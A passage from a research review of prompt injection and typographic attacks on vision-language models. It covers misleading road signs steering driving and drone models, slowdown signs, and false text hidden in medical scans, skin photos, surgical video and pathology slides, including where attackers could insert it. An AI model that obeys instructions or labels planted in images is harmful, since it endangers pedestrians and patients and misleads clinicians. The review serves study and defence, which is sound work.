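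The team also used signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English to get DriveLM to turn left through a crossing that pedestrians were using. Bystanders who don't read the language would be less likely to notice the sign's purpose. GPT-4o recognised a real stop sign and advised stopping, but recommended a left turn once a CHAI sign was also in view. These are single demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

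### Wording, colour and the SceneTAP comparison

SceneTAP uses a VLM to choose a misleading text and where to put it in one particular picture, and it doesn't try again if the result fails. The attacker must therefore know exactly what the camera will film. When Burbano and colleagues also designed CHAI signs for single frames, success on the landing task with GPT-4o rose from 72.8% to 84.4% on those frames. On new scenes it fell to 48.4%, compared with 71.4% for signs designed on many pictures. A sign that has to work on passing traffic should therefore be designed on many pictures.

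CHAI beat SceneTAP in every comparison. In the landing task with GPT-4o, it succeeded more than ten times as often, but in the driving task with InternVL2.5, its lead of seven percentage points was smaller than the reported uncertainty. CHAI's team ran the comparison and had to adapt SceneTAP's code to tasks it was not built for, which may have lowered SceneTAP's success rates. SceneTAP still made GPT-4o output the attacker's command in 55.7% of the driving pictures, compared with 6.2% without an attack, so an attacker might do quite well against such a model without an elaborate search.

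To learn how much each stage of the search contributes, the team left out one at a time:

| Test | Model | Weaker wording, optimised colours | CHAI's phrases, plain colours | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing | InternVL2.5 | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Driving, "proceed" only | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Driving, "proceed" only | InternVL2.5 | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

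The team concludes that wording matters more than appearance. This is clear for landing, where optimised colours did almost nothing for a badly worded sign. The driving rows seem to show a smaller effect, but they probably understate it, because the "weaker" wording was a random phrase from CHAI's own list and had already been through the first stage. Part of the gain in the last column may also come from picking the best phrase on the list, because the plain-colour test covered all of them.

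Colour still made a large difference to GPT-4o. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the researchers do not yet know why, which is a problem for anyone testing a vehicle's safety.

The team also computed wordless adversarial patches for the landing task, using full access to the weights of another open model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison with CHAI is rough because the models differ, but readable words seem to work better here with less space and less access to the model.

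### Corrupted navigation text

CHAI used general-purpose chatbot models. The most similar study of a purpose-built driving model is *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. It corrupted the written input, for example by scrambling words, changing capital letters or adding wrong characters, but did not allow new instructions. It left the camera images unchanged, so it did not test signs. The text errors could come from speech recognition that mishears a passenger, but an attacker would need access to the digital text to introduce them deliberately.

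In the open-loop tests, the models processed 195 recorded scenes, and their choices did not affect what came next. The attacker could try many corruptions per scene and needed only one to succeed. Under these favorable conditions, the attack changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1's written reasoning in 76% to 89% of scenes, depending on which part of the reasoning it targeted. In closed-loop simulation on 50 clips, the attacker applied one random corruption at each step, without searching for an effective one. The success rate was then at most 62% for reasoning and 72% for the driving path. An attack on the path counted as successful if the corruption increased the car's deviation from its course by more than a set amount over a run of consecutive steps. This criterion is much easier to meet than causing a crash, but collisions and wrong-lane driving also became more frequent.

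Corrupted text often changed the driving model's explanation without changing its path, and sometimes changed the path with little change in the explanation. A roadside sign that appears in the model's reasoning might therefore have no effect on the steering. It is more worrying when the path changes but the explanation barely does. NVIDIA presents the written reasoning as a way to inspect and audit the model's decisions, but an auditor who reads a sensible explanation can't be sure that the path was sensible too.

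Recorded scenes may also give a false impression of how much a driving model relies on its cameras. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded the images given to a model called Impromptu-VLA and found that its driving depended on them to a different extent in recorded scenes than in interactive simulation. Such a model also receives data about the car's recent motion, which could weaken a sign's effect. CHAI's driving results come from still photographs, so they can't establish how a moving car would respond.

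### Signs that slow a robot down

An attack can succeed by delaying a vehicle's decision without changing it. A model that reasons in writing takes longer the more it writes. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) looked for text that would make such a model reason at length. They assumed that the attacker does not know the prompt, which is more realistic than CHAI's assumptions. They searched using one model, Gemma3, then tested the four best texts on 3,000 new road pictures with Gemma3 and two other models.

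Every text slowed every model, increasing response times by a factor of 1.15 to 2.24 for Kimi-VL, 1.81 to 3.11 for Qwen3-VL and 2.25 to 6.96 for Gemma3. The largest factor is less impressive than it looks because the team had developed the texts on Gemma3. Random text of the same general kind had almost no effect, so the extra reading alone does not explain the delay. The delay seems to arise because the text poses a problem that conflicts with the scene, and the model keeps switching between the two.

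The team then printed a sign on A3 paper and filmed it indoors from about two metres away, using a camera on a robot vehicle. Response times rose by a factor of 4.74 for Kimi-VL, 2.06 for Qwen3-VL and 2.03 for Gemma3. The scene was static and the team repeated each measurement only three times, so the factors are rough.

These models were slow even without an attack. In one example, a picture took 8.2 seconds to process with random text and 47.7 seconds with an attack text. Even eight seconds is too long for braking a car in traffic. For a model that gives advice, like Waymo's VLM, a delay might only mean that a hint arrives too late to be useful. A model like Alpamayo 2 Edge is a more interesting target because it decides when to reason at length, and a strange sign might prompt it to do so. A developer can limit the damage by capping the time or the number of words and switching to a simpler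 response at the limit, although a cap may also cut off reasoning that the vehicle needed.

### Would a production vehicle react the same way?

The main objection to CHAI is that vehicles on the road do not work like the systems it attacked. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Intel's self-driving subsidiary Mobileye said that such an attack would matter only if a car relied solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model.

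Mobileye says one component of its system proposes a route and another checks whether it is safe, with a fallback route available. In its simplified example, camera, radar and lidar vote on whether to brake. Waymo says a separate validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. According to NVIDIA, the driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI system in parallel with a classical safety system.

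These checks should work best against the most alarming of CHAI's results. If a sign causes a model to drive into a crossing, lidar and radar still detect the pedestrians, which gives the validation layer clear grounds for rejecting the path. The reasoning is sound, but it relies on companies' descriptions of their own products, none of which includes results from tests with misleading signs.

It is more limited than Mobileye suggests. A sign could also make a car do something lawful and physically safe but wrong, such as stopping for no reason, taking a detour or turning round. Lidar measures shapes, which doesn't show whether a notice is genuine. In Waymo's own example of the burning vehicle, its VLM can prompt a change of route even when the lanes are clear. A false notice about a danger ahead might have the same effect, though this is untested speculation.

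A map can expose a fake permanent sign, but Waymo also wants its cars to respond to sudden detours and temporary stop signs, which no map contains in advance. Mobileye says its system gives less weight to a new sign if other cars have not followed it. This does little to protect the first cars that pass, and the attacker in CHAI can remove the message before many more cars arrive.

The protection also varies between companies. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* describes XPENG's robotaxi as running a "pure vision" version of VLA 2.0. That suggests the car has no lidar to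 check the cameras against, and XPENG plans driverless trials by the end of 2026. Mobileye's objection was stronger when the company raised it in February than it is now.

The CHAI team had addressed the point in general terms before Ismail's article appeared. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the two professors who led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects VLMs to play a major role in future robots and vehicles. He sees finding weaknesses before anyone exploits them as the researchers' job. This is a good reason to do the research, but it implies that the results are mainly about future vehicles.

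Burbano and colleagues argue more directly, saying they tested unmodified models because commercial autonomous vehicles allow people to install them. They cite the documentation of PX4, an autopilot mainly for drones, so their argument works better for drones than for cars. A carmaker has far more reason to add lidar and an independent check than someone who connects a public VLM to a drone, who may well add neither and end up with a system close to the one in the landing test.

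They also argue that training a model on driving data would not by itself remove the weakness, but they leave testing this to future work. Outside researchers could now run that test, because NVIDIA has published Alpamayo 2 Edge and ReasonBreak has already run earlier Alpamayo models in closed-loop simulation. Researchers could add misleading signs to the simulated streets and run the model with and without a safety layer that can reject its path. This would show how much of the protection comes from driving-specific training and how much from the safety layer.

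## Can text hidden in a medical image change a diagnosis?

In laboratory tests, text in a medical image can often change a model's diagnosis. General-purpose VLMs that reported a tumour in a clean image have described the organ as healthy when the image contained an instruction to do so. In another test, adding one false word to the corner of a skin photograph made almost every answer wrong. Unlike text on a roadside sign, though, this text has to get into a file, and in a hospital a doctor normally looks at the image before anyone acts on a model's answer.

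### From the scanner to the model

Suppose an outside radiology practice scans a patient's abdomen and hands over the images on a disc. The hospital copies them to its image server. A doctor later opens them in a web browser and sends one to a VLM that another company runs.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025) identifies several points where someone could add text to an image before it reaches the model. The outside practice creates the file, the disc often has no protection, and the servers that transfer images vary in security. A malicious browser extension could also alter what the doctor sends. At a 2026 radiology congress, covered in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026), the radiologist Brendan Kelly named the headers of DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, as a particular weakness.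 These headers hold written details about the patient and the scan. For operations, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir et al., 2026) identifies the connection between the surgical camera and the model as the most likely weak point, especially if the model runs in the cloud.

| Where someone adds the text | Who could do it | Does the doctor see the altered image? |
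|---|---|---|
| Outside clinic or disc | Clinic staff or anyone who handles the disc | Yes |
| Hospital image server | An insider or an intruder in the network | Usually |
| File header | Anyone who can edit the file | Only if the viewing software displays that field |
| Doctor's browser | The maker of a malicious extension | Not necessarily |
| Link to a cloud model | Someone who intercepts the connection | No |

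An attacker needs to hide the text only in the first two cases. In the later ones, the doctor may see the clean original while the model processes an altered copy. But an attacker who controls the browser or the link could probably also change the model's answer on its way back, and so wouldn't need an injection. Injection is most useful to an attacker who can alter the image early but can't reach the model or its output, and that attacker has to hide the text from the doctor.

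Getting into a hospital network is not especially hard. Behrends describes how one phishing email in 2021 let criminals spread ransomware through the Irish health service and shut down its computers across the country. That attack did not involve prompt injection, so it is evidence only that attackers can get into the network.

### An instruction to report a healthy organ

Clusmann and colleagues ran the first substantial test of the attack in medicine. They used images from 18 patients with laboratory-confirmed cancers that looked highly suspicious, three patients for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images of the gut, and microscope images of stained tissue. They gave the model each image with a request to describe it and a template for the answer.

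The team then added an instruction to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. Depending on the trial, they typed the instruction into the prompt, placed it in the image, or placed it in a different image sent just before. They ran 594 attacks in total on four models: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Reka Core. All four date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. The team left out Google's Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images.

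A physician checked whether each answer reported the cancer. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that did not. Every image contained a cancer, so a perfect model would have a rate of 0%. Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the rise in this figure:

attack success rate = miss rate with injection − miss rate without injection

GPT-4o missed 22% of lesions in clean images and 89% with an injection, so the attack success rate was 89% − 22% = 67%. If the model's answer said it was ignoring the disease as instructed, that did not count as a miss, so these rates are slightly conservative.

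| Model | Missed, clean | Missed, with injection | Reported attack success rate | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

For Claude 3 Opus, subtracting one average from the other gives 35%, not the reported 33%. The two averages may cover slightly different sets of answers, since the team scored only 81 injected answers for this model and 162 for GPT-4o.

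The last column was calculated for this report with the formula used earlier for the robot car. It shows the share of lesions that a model would have reported without the attack but missed because of it. That share is the same for Reka Core and GPT-4o. Reka Core looks more resistant by the reported rate because it detected fewer lesions without the attack.

These figures pool all three ways of delivering the instruction, including typed text, so they don't isolate the effect of hidden writing. Putting the instruction in an earlier image did less harm overall than the other two methods. The team also tested tiny letters, and near-black letters on black, the usual background of a radiology image. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed the faint text about as readily as large, clear text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 58% with clear text and 33% with faint text. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from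 69% to 14%, which is lower than its rate on clean images, so the faint text probably had no effect on it.

The study included only eighteen patients, and asking a model about the same image several times doesn't enlarge the sample. The average attack success rate ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides, but with three patients per image type, one unusual case could move these rates by up to a third. The overall result is more reliable than these comparisons because the miss rate rose significantly in every model. Since all the patients had cancer, the study could not show whether an injection can also cause a false alarm.

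### A second look at the same image

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: adding a sentence that asked the model to keep to the highest ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and search for malicious content, and combining the two. None of them helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 35 to 15 of the 54 scenarios (64.8% to 27.8%).

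The second copy failed because it processed the same image with the same weakness. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, examined this problem in a skin cancer system built from small open models. One component looks up similar past cases, and a VLM then gives a verdict. The team wrote a false diagnosis over the lesion in the photograph. The two components could have caught each other's errors, but they were often wrong together.

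Both components were wrong in 43% of the cases that contained any error when the system searched for similar cases using the whole photograph, and in 71% when it first cropped the photograph to the lesion. Shrinking the whole photograph made the letters too small for the search component to read, while cropping kept them legible. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, two wrong components always agreed, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would not have gone off.

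Paul and colleagues also tested neutral words of the same size and contrast, a control that many such studies lack. These words did not shift the search towards either diagnosis, so the meaning of the false text seems to have mattered, not just the patch of skin it covered.

### One false word

The 2025 cancer study gave the model a command. Most later medical tests use false labels instead, which is closer to a typographic attack, though the researchers usually call it prompt injection.

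Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, through the same websites that patients and doctors use. They used 52 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). Half showed melanomas and half showed harmless moles, and a laboratory had confirmed every diagnosis. The team asked each model whether the lesion was benign or malignant, along with other questions, such as its size and position, and repeated every query three times. They then added one word, the opposite of the true diagnosis, to a corner of each image, to the file's metadata (written information stored with the image), or to both.

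The models were right on 58% to 62% of clean images, not much better than a coin toss. With the false word added, accuracy was 0% in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, and at most 1.9% in the other two. Average accuracy on the other questions barely changed, from 45.9% to 44.3%, and the models stated about as much confidence as before. Repeated queries produced the same wrong diagnosis 98% to 100% of the time, noticeably more agreement than on clean images, so someone who repeated a question to check the answer would become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

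The metadata result is the most surprising, because the picture was unchanged. Güler and colleagues did not establish how the metadata reached the models. Software on each company's website may have passed it to them. If so, a hospital that connects to the same model in another way might not have the problem.

The team describes its design as a worst case, since the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to write the opposite. But an attacker without that knowledge could still write "benign" on every image. If the models followed the word as consistently as they did here, they would miss every melanoma and get every mole right. Accuracy on this sample would be 50%, only slightly below the clean result, so a hospital that monitored accuracy alone could easily overlook the attack. In ordinary practice, where most moles are harmless, accuracy might even go up.

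The weak results on clean images may also explain part of the collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even without an attack. A model that gets little evidence from the picture has little to weigh against clear text, as the formula from Barua and colleagues would predict, so a model with better medical vision might resist more. Labels in the corner of a medical image are also often true. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, but there seem to be no published medical tests of the new versions yet.

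False text can also make a model report disease in a healthy patient. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten VLMs whether brain MRI studies showed a tumour. They used 600 studies, a much larger sample than the other papers used. On clean images, the median model reported a tumour in 41% of the healthy cases. When the team placed a visible false radiology report in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy case.

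When they then used text that human reviewers could not see, the median false alarm rate was 84%, and median accuracy dropped from 69% to 43%. Text can therefore escape human reviewers and still mislead a model, which the work on hidden lettering in everyday photographs had left open. Prompts designed to make the models resist such text brought the median false alarm rate down to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy case. A false alarm is less dangerous than a missed cancer, but it can lead to further scans or a biopsy, and many false alarms would take up radiologists' time.

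### Surgical video

In surgery, a model may have to interpret video, where text can appear and disappear. Zhang and colleagues used 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, most 30 seconds long, covering eight tasks. The models had to spot sponges, needles and specimen bags left in the body, detect bleeding and polyps, recognise the stage of an operation, and grade the surgeon's skill. They also had to judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to remove a gallbladder safely.

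The added text looked like a status line from other software, such as a notice that bleeding detection was active and had found no bleeding. It contained no command. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Clean | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
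| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Longer exposure did more harm in every model, but even a single frame caused measurable harm. A 30-second clip at 25 frames a second has 750 frames, so it is odd that one of them could reduce o4-mini-high's correct answers by about a third. Video models often process only a sample of the frames, and the first and last may well be among them. If so, an attacker who can interrupt the signal for an instant could have a large effect, provided the interruption hits a frame the model uses.

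Typing a false statement into the prompt lowered scores about as much as showing the overlay throughout the video, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.45 and o4-mini-high to 0.21. This agrees with earlier evidence that VLMs handle words in images much as they handle typed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust of the four models, all of which are now old, and it occasionally warned that the text did not match the video.

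The team looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. On the clips with bleeding, an overlay denying it reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.00 to 0.57 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the clips without bleeding, an overlay announcing it reduced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.70 to 0.03 for Qwen 2.5-VL. A model that was guessing would have been right about half the time, so Qwen 2.5-VL must have followed the overlay almost every time.

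Zhang and colleagues also disguised the false text, once as a readout from surgical equipment and once as small red letters. For o4-mini-high, the fake readout worked as well as the plain overlay, and accuracy was 0.50 with either. For the other three models, both disguises did less harm than the plain overlay. An attacker who needs to avoid the surgical team's attention would therefore usually have to accept a weaker attack.

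Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. They had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. When the bleeding clips carried a false overlay, this raised accuracy from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL and from 57% to 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 77%, and o4-mini-high fell from 50% to 37%. With ten clips and three runs, that drop is about four answers out of 30, so it may be partly chance.

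The written steps were often wrong as well, particularly on flow and quantity, and less so on colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts the model's perception of the scene as well as changing its final decision. A simpler explanation also fits their evidence. The overlay could determine the verdict first, and the model could then generate observations to match, which would be harder for the colour of blood than for something vague like quantity. They suggest an alarm for cases where the intermediate steps contradict the verdict, but it would miss any case where the model had generated steps that agree with the verdict.

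### Does medical training help?

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) suggest that medical training increases a model's resistance to these attacks. They tested 18 cancer cases of the same six types as in the 2025 study, and included MedGemma, Google's open medical VLM. The attack success rate was 38% for MedGemma, 48% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% for GPT-5 and 69% for Claude 4.1 Opus. This gives some support to the idea that a model trained on medical images relies more on the image.

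That conclusion is tentative at best, because it rests on one medical model and 18 cases. The conference abstract also gives no miss rates for clean images. If attack success was measured as a rise in the miss rate, MedGemma's figure could be low because it already missed more cancers on clean images, as Reka Core did.

A much larger test suggests the opposite. *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) placed false captions inside medical images and measured accuracy on classification questions, where guessing would score about 42%. GPT-5.2 fell from 70.2% to 6.4%. Lingshu-7B, a medical model that had the best score on clean images, fell from 78.8% to 1.2%, and Hulu-Med-32B, another medical model, fell from 68.4% to 1.3%. The medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B had the highest accuracy with the false captions, at 22.7%, still far below guessing.

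Training models to resist misleading text helped somewhat. Guasch-Martí and colleagues trained their own medical models on bone X-rays with misleading text, then tested them on other kinds of image. The larger model's accuracy with false captions rose from 3.5% to 16.2%, with no loss on ordinary tests. Some of the resistance carried over to new image types, but far too little for diagnosis.

A model's resistance to injected text is also a poor guide to its resistance to computed pixel changes, which are adversarial perturbations rather than prompt injection. Shiroshima and Takemoto computed such changes on other models and tried them on these four. The changes succeeded only 17% of the time against Claude 4.1 Opus, the model most vulnerable to injection, and 44% of the time against GPT-5. With full access to MedGemma's weights, the researchers succeeded against it more than 80% of the time.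 In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) changed only the background of a scan, away from the area a doctor would examine, and still got wrong but plausible diagnoses from several VLMs.

### What hospitals are allowed to use

Most of these experiments used general chatbots, which no regulator has approved for diagnosis. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise diagnostic software before a company can sell it, and the newest products it has cleared work differently from chatbots. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a tool, cleared in September 2026, that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The tool uses a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but it doesn't write a report, so hidden text can't make it write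 that the lungs are healthy. Writing on the X-ray might still change what the tool marks if the underlying model learned to represent words, but this typographic attack would need to be tested.

Companies are developing products that do write reports. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA gave this designation in March to Cognita CXR, a VLM that drafts chest X-ray reports. Aidoc (2026) announced the same designation for its First Read software in June, and Harrison.ai announced its own in November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and is meant to speed up access to a promising device, but it does not permit the company to sell the device. The FDA is still working out how to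 regulate generative products of this type, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

None of these announcements is a clearance, so as of late 2026 American hospitals do not seem to have an FDA-cleared VLM that drafts radiology reports. However, the two kinds of product are closely related. Aidoc built First Read on the same architecture as a CT triage tool that the FDA has cleared, and the company's software runs in nearly 2,000 hospitals. HOPPR (2026) sells developers a VLM that turns chest X-rays into structured text for use in their own applications. If a VLM like that follows instructions in images, every product built on it could have the same weakness.

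For now, the risk is mostly outside authorised medical devices. Güler and colleagues note that patients and non-specialists routinely send skin photographs to consumer chatbots, and a hospital doctor with a browser can do the same with a scan.

### Would a clinician catch the error?

A specialist who examined the images in the 2025 cancer study would very likely have seen the tumours, because the team had picked cancers that looked highly suspicious. Likewise, a surgeon looking at a bleeding vessel would very likely see the blood even if the software reported no bleeding. Aidoc says that clinicians must still approve any report its software drafts. If they keep reading every image as carefully as they do now, they would catch most of the false answers in these experiments.

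But companies sell report-drafting software to save reading time. Hall reports an 18% gain in efficiency for Cognita CXR, based on preliminary data. Radiologists save some of that time by typing less, but they may also be looking less closely when the draft reports nothing wrong. Aidoc itself lists automation bias, accepting a machine's answer too readily, as a known risk of such software. A radiologist in the Connecticut Hospital Association's article worries that her profession could dilute its expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

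A manipulated draft may also be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake. In the skin cancer test, the false word reversed the diagnosis but left the rest of the description about as plausible as before, so the answer contained no obvious contradiction. Surgical teams count their materials because a sponge hidden behind an organ is easy to overlook, and software that took over the count would remove the check that could expose its error. In triage, a false answer could leave an urgent case at the back of the queue and cause harm before any doctor reads the scan.

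Zhang and colleagues argue that human oversight of the video display is not enough, because false text can pass for an equipment readout. Their results don't quite establish this, since they tested models and not surgical teams. None of these studies measured how often clinicians would accept a manipulated answer. Researchers could measure this by giving radiologists real cases with draft reports, some altered by an injection, and comparing how many cancers they miss with how many they miss when reading unaided.

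A patient who photographs a mole at home has no such second reader. Güler and colleagues warn that a confident "benign" from a chatbot could delay a biopsy. Gemini 3.1 Pro posed that risk even when nobody had altered the image.

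## Can ordinary labels mislead a diagnostic model when nobody is attacking?

Pathologists often write on their glass slides. They may circle a tumour for a colleague who will test its genes, or note beside the tissue how many lymph nodes contain cancer. When a scanner digitises the slide, the handwriting becomes part of the image, and a VLM can read it along with the tissue. An honest mistake in a note can mislead the model much as an attacker's false caption would, even if the hospital's network is secure.

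### Pen marks and hospital logos

*A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly such notes affect a diagnosis. The researchers used 42 slide images and asked three kinds of question: how far a bowel tumour had grown, how many lymph nodes contained breast cancer, and which mutation a thyroid cancer carried. Each slide came in three versions, with no label, a true label or a false one. They showed each version three times to each of three models, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which gave 42 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,134 answers.

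A second experiment used 30 slides of prostate and ovarian cancer. The team added the logo of an invented hospital, either a "National Prostate Cancer Center" or its ovarian counterpart, and asked which of five organs the tumour came from. This produced another 810 answers. The team then repeated both experiments with an extra instruction to look only at the tissue, which brought the total to 3,888 answers.

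The table shows the share of correct answers without that instruction. The first column averages the three pen-label tasks, weighted by the number of slides in each.

| Model | No pen label | True label | False label | No logo | Fitting logo | Misleading logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 90% | 7% |
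| GPT-4o | 43% | 84% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% |

The logo result is stranger than the pen-label result, because a pen label is at least about the patient, while a logo only names a hospital. GPT-4o did no better than guessing among the five organs without a logo, but its answers matched the logo every time one was present.

The extra instruction, to disregard labels and watermarks because they could be misleading, made no significant difference overall. With false labels and logos, accuracy went from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. With true ones, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, whereas a model that had stopped using them would be expected to become less accurate. The team also asked the models to flag anything suspicious, but false labels clearly raised the number of flags only in the thyroid task.

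The set-up was somewhat artificial. The labels came from the handwriting function in Microsoft Word, and the false tumour stages and lymph node counts were at least two steps from the truth, so the study doesn't show the effect of smaller errors. The models received one file of at most 5 MB per slide, whereas a pathologist can zoom in anywhere. No pathologists answered the same questions with the same false labels, so there is no human error rate for comparison. All three models are also old, although the April 2026 test with one false word on skin photographs found a similar collapse in much newer ones.

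These figures come from the preprint. NEJM AI published the study in 2025, and heise online's *AI in medicine* lists the same three models for that version. Universitätsmedizin Mainz's *Forschende aus Mainz und Dresden beschreiben mögliche Schwachstelle populärer KI-Modelle* (2025) describes the same pattern, with nearly perfect accuracy when labels were true and accuracy close to zero when they were false. The release adds that models trained specifically on tissue slides are presumably less prone to such errors. The study didn't test this, and most of the medical models in the false-caption experiment described earlier did no better than general ones.

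### How common is writing on slides?

Clusmann and colleagues checked 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, for such marks. On average, 11.6% had pen marks, ranging from 0.9% in the ovarian cancer collection to 32.8% in the prostate collection. Curators may have erased marks or cropped slides before uploading them, so the archive may understate how common marks are in everyday practice. Five German pathology institutions therefore each screened at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the past five years. In these cases, 18.1% of slides had marks, and 66.6% of the marked slides had readable text.

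Multiplying the two German figures gives the share of slides with readable text:

0.181 × 0.666 ≈ 0.12, or about 12%

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of these slides carry a wrong note. Then about 12 slides in every 10,000 would be at risk (0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012). A laboratory that scans 100,000 slides a year would have about 120 of them.

Even if the 1% figure were right, not all of these slides would lead to a wrong diagnosis, because some notes give only a case number, and a wrong case number contains no information about the tumour. But 120 slides a year would still be far more than anyone would expect from deliberate attacks on one laboratory.

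### Correct labels inflate test scores

A true label causes a different problem. If a hospital tests a model on slides from its own archive, some of the slides may have the answer written on them. Let a be the model's accuracy on unmarked slides and f the share of slides with a label that reveals the answer. If the model always follows such labels, its measured accuracy is

(1 − f) × a + f

With a = 50% and f = 12%, the score is 56%. If a third of the slides reveal the answer, the score rises to 67%. The model would then perform worse than the hospital expected on fresh slides, which nobody has annotated yet.

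Text in the image seems to account for a small part of the answer leakage in published test sets. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six collections of medical images and found 65 high-risk cases in which text in the image could reveal the answer or narrow it down. The questions themselves leaked much more. A panel of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question and image, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. In some questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening out the lengths lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

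Some models for tissue slides barely need the slide to answer questions about it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested SlideChat, a VLM for answering questions about whole slides, on 1,227 questions. It was right 74.8% of the time with the slide and 74.4% without it. Before its training on slides, SlideChat's underlying language model scored 43.5% without the slide, and always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 40.7%. So about 31 points came from regularities SlideChat learned in training, and the slide added almost nothing. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) likewise found that several pathology models kept much of their accuracy when the image was missing or belonged to another case.

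The evidence on chest X-ray models is more mixed. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical language model that received no image scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that received one. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

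The team then replaced each X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite finding. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to everything. Three other VLMs and an image-only classifier changed some answers, but kept about half of those that had been correct for the original X-ray. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

This complicates testing for prompt injection. A model like LLaVA-Med-7B, which gives the same answer for every image, would presumably look perfectly resistant to false labels on these questions. A low attack success rate is reassuring only if the model also changes its answer when the anatomy changes. Zhang and colleagues propose that every evaluation of a slide model include runs without the slide and runs with another patient's slide, which would be easy to add.

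### When the notes contradict the X-ray

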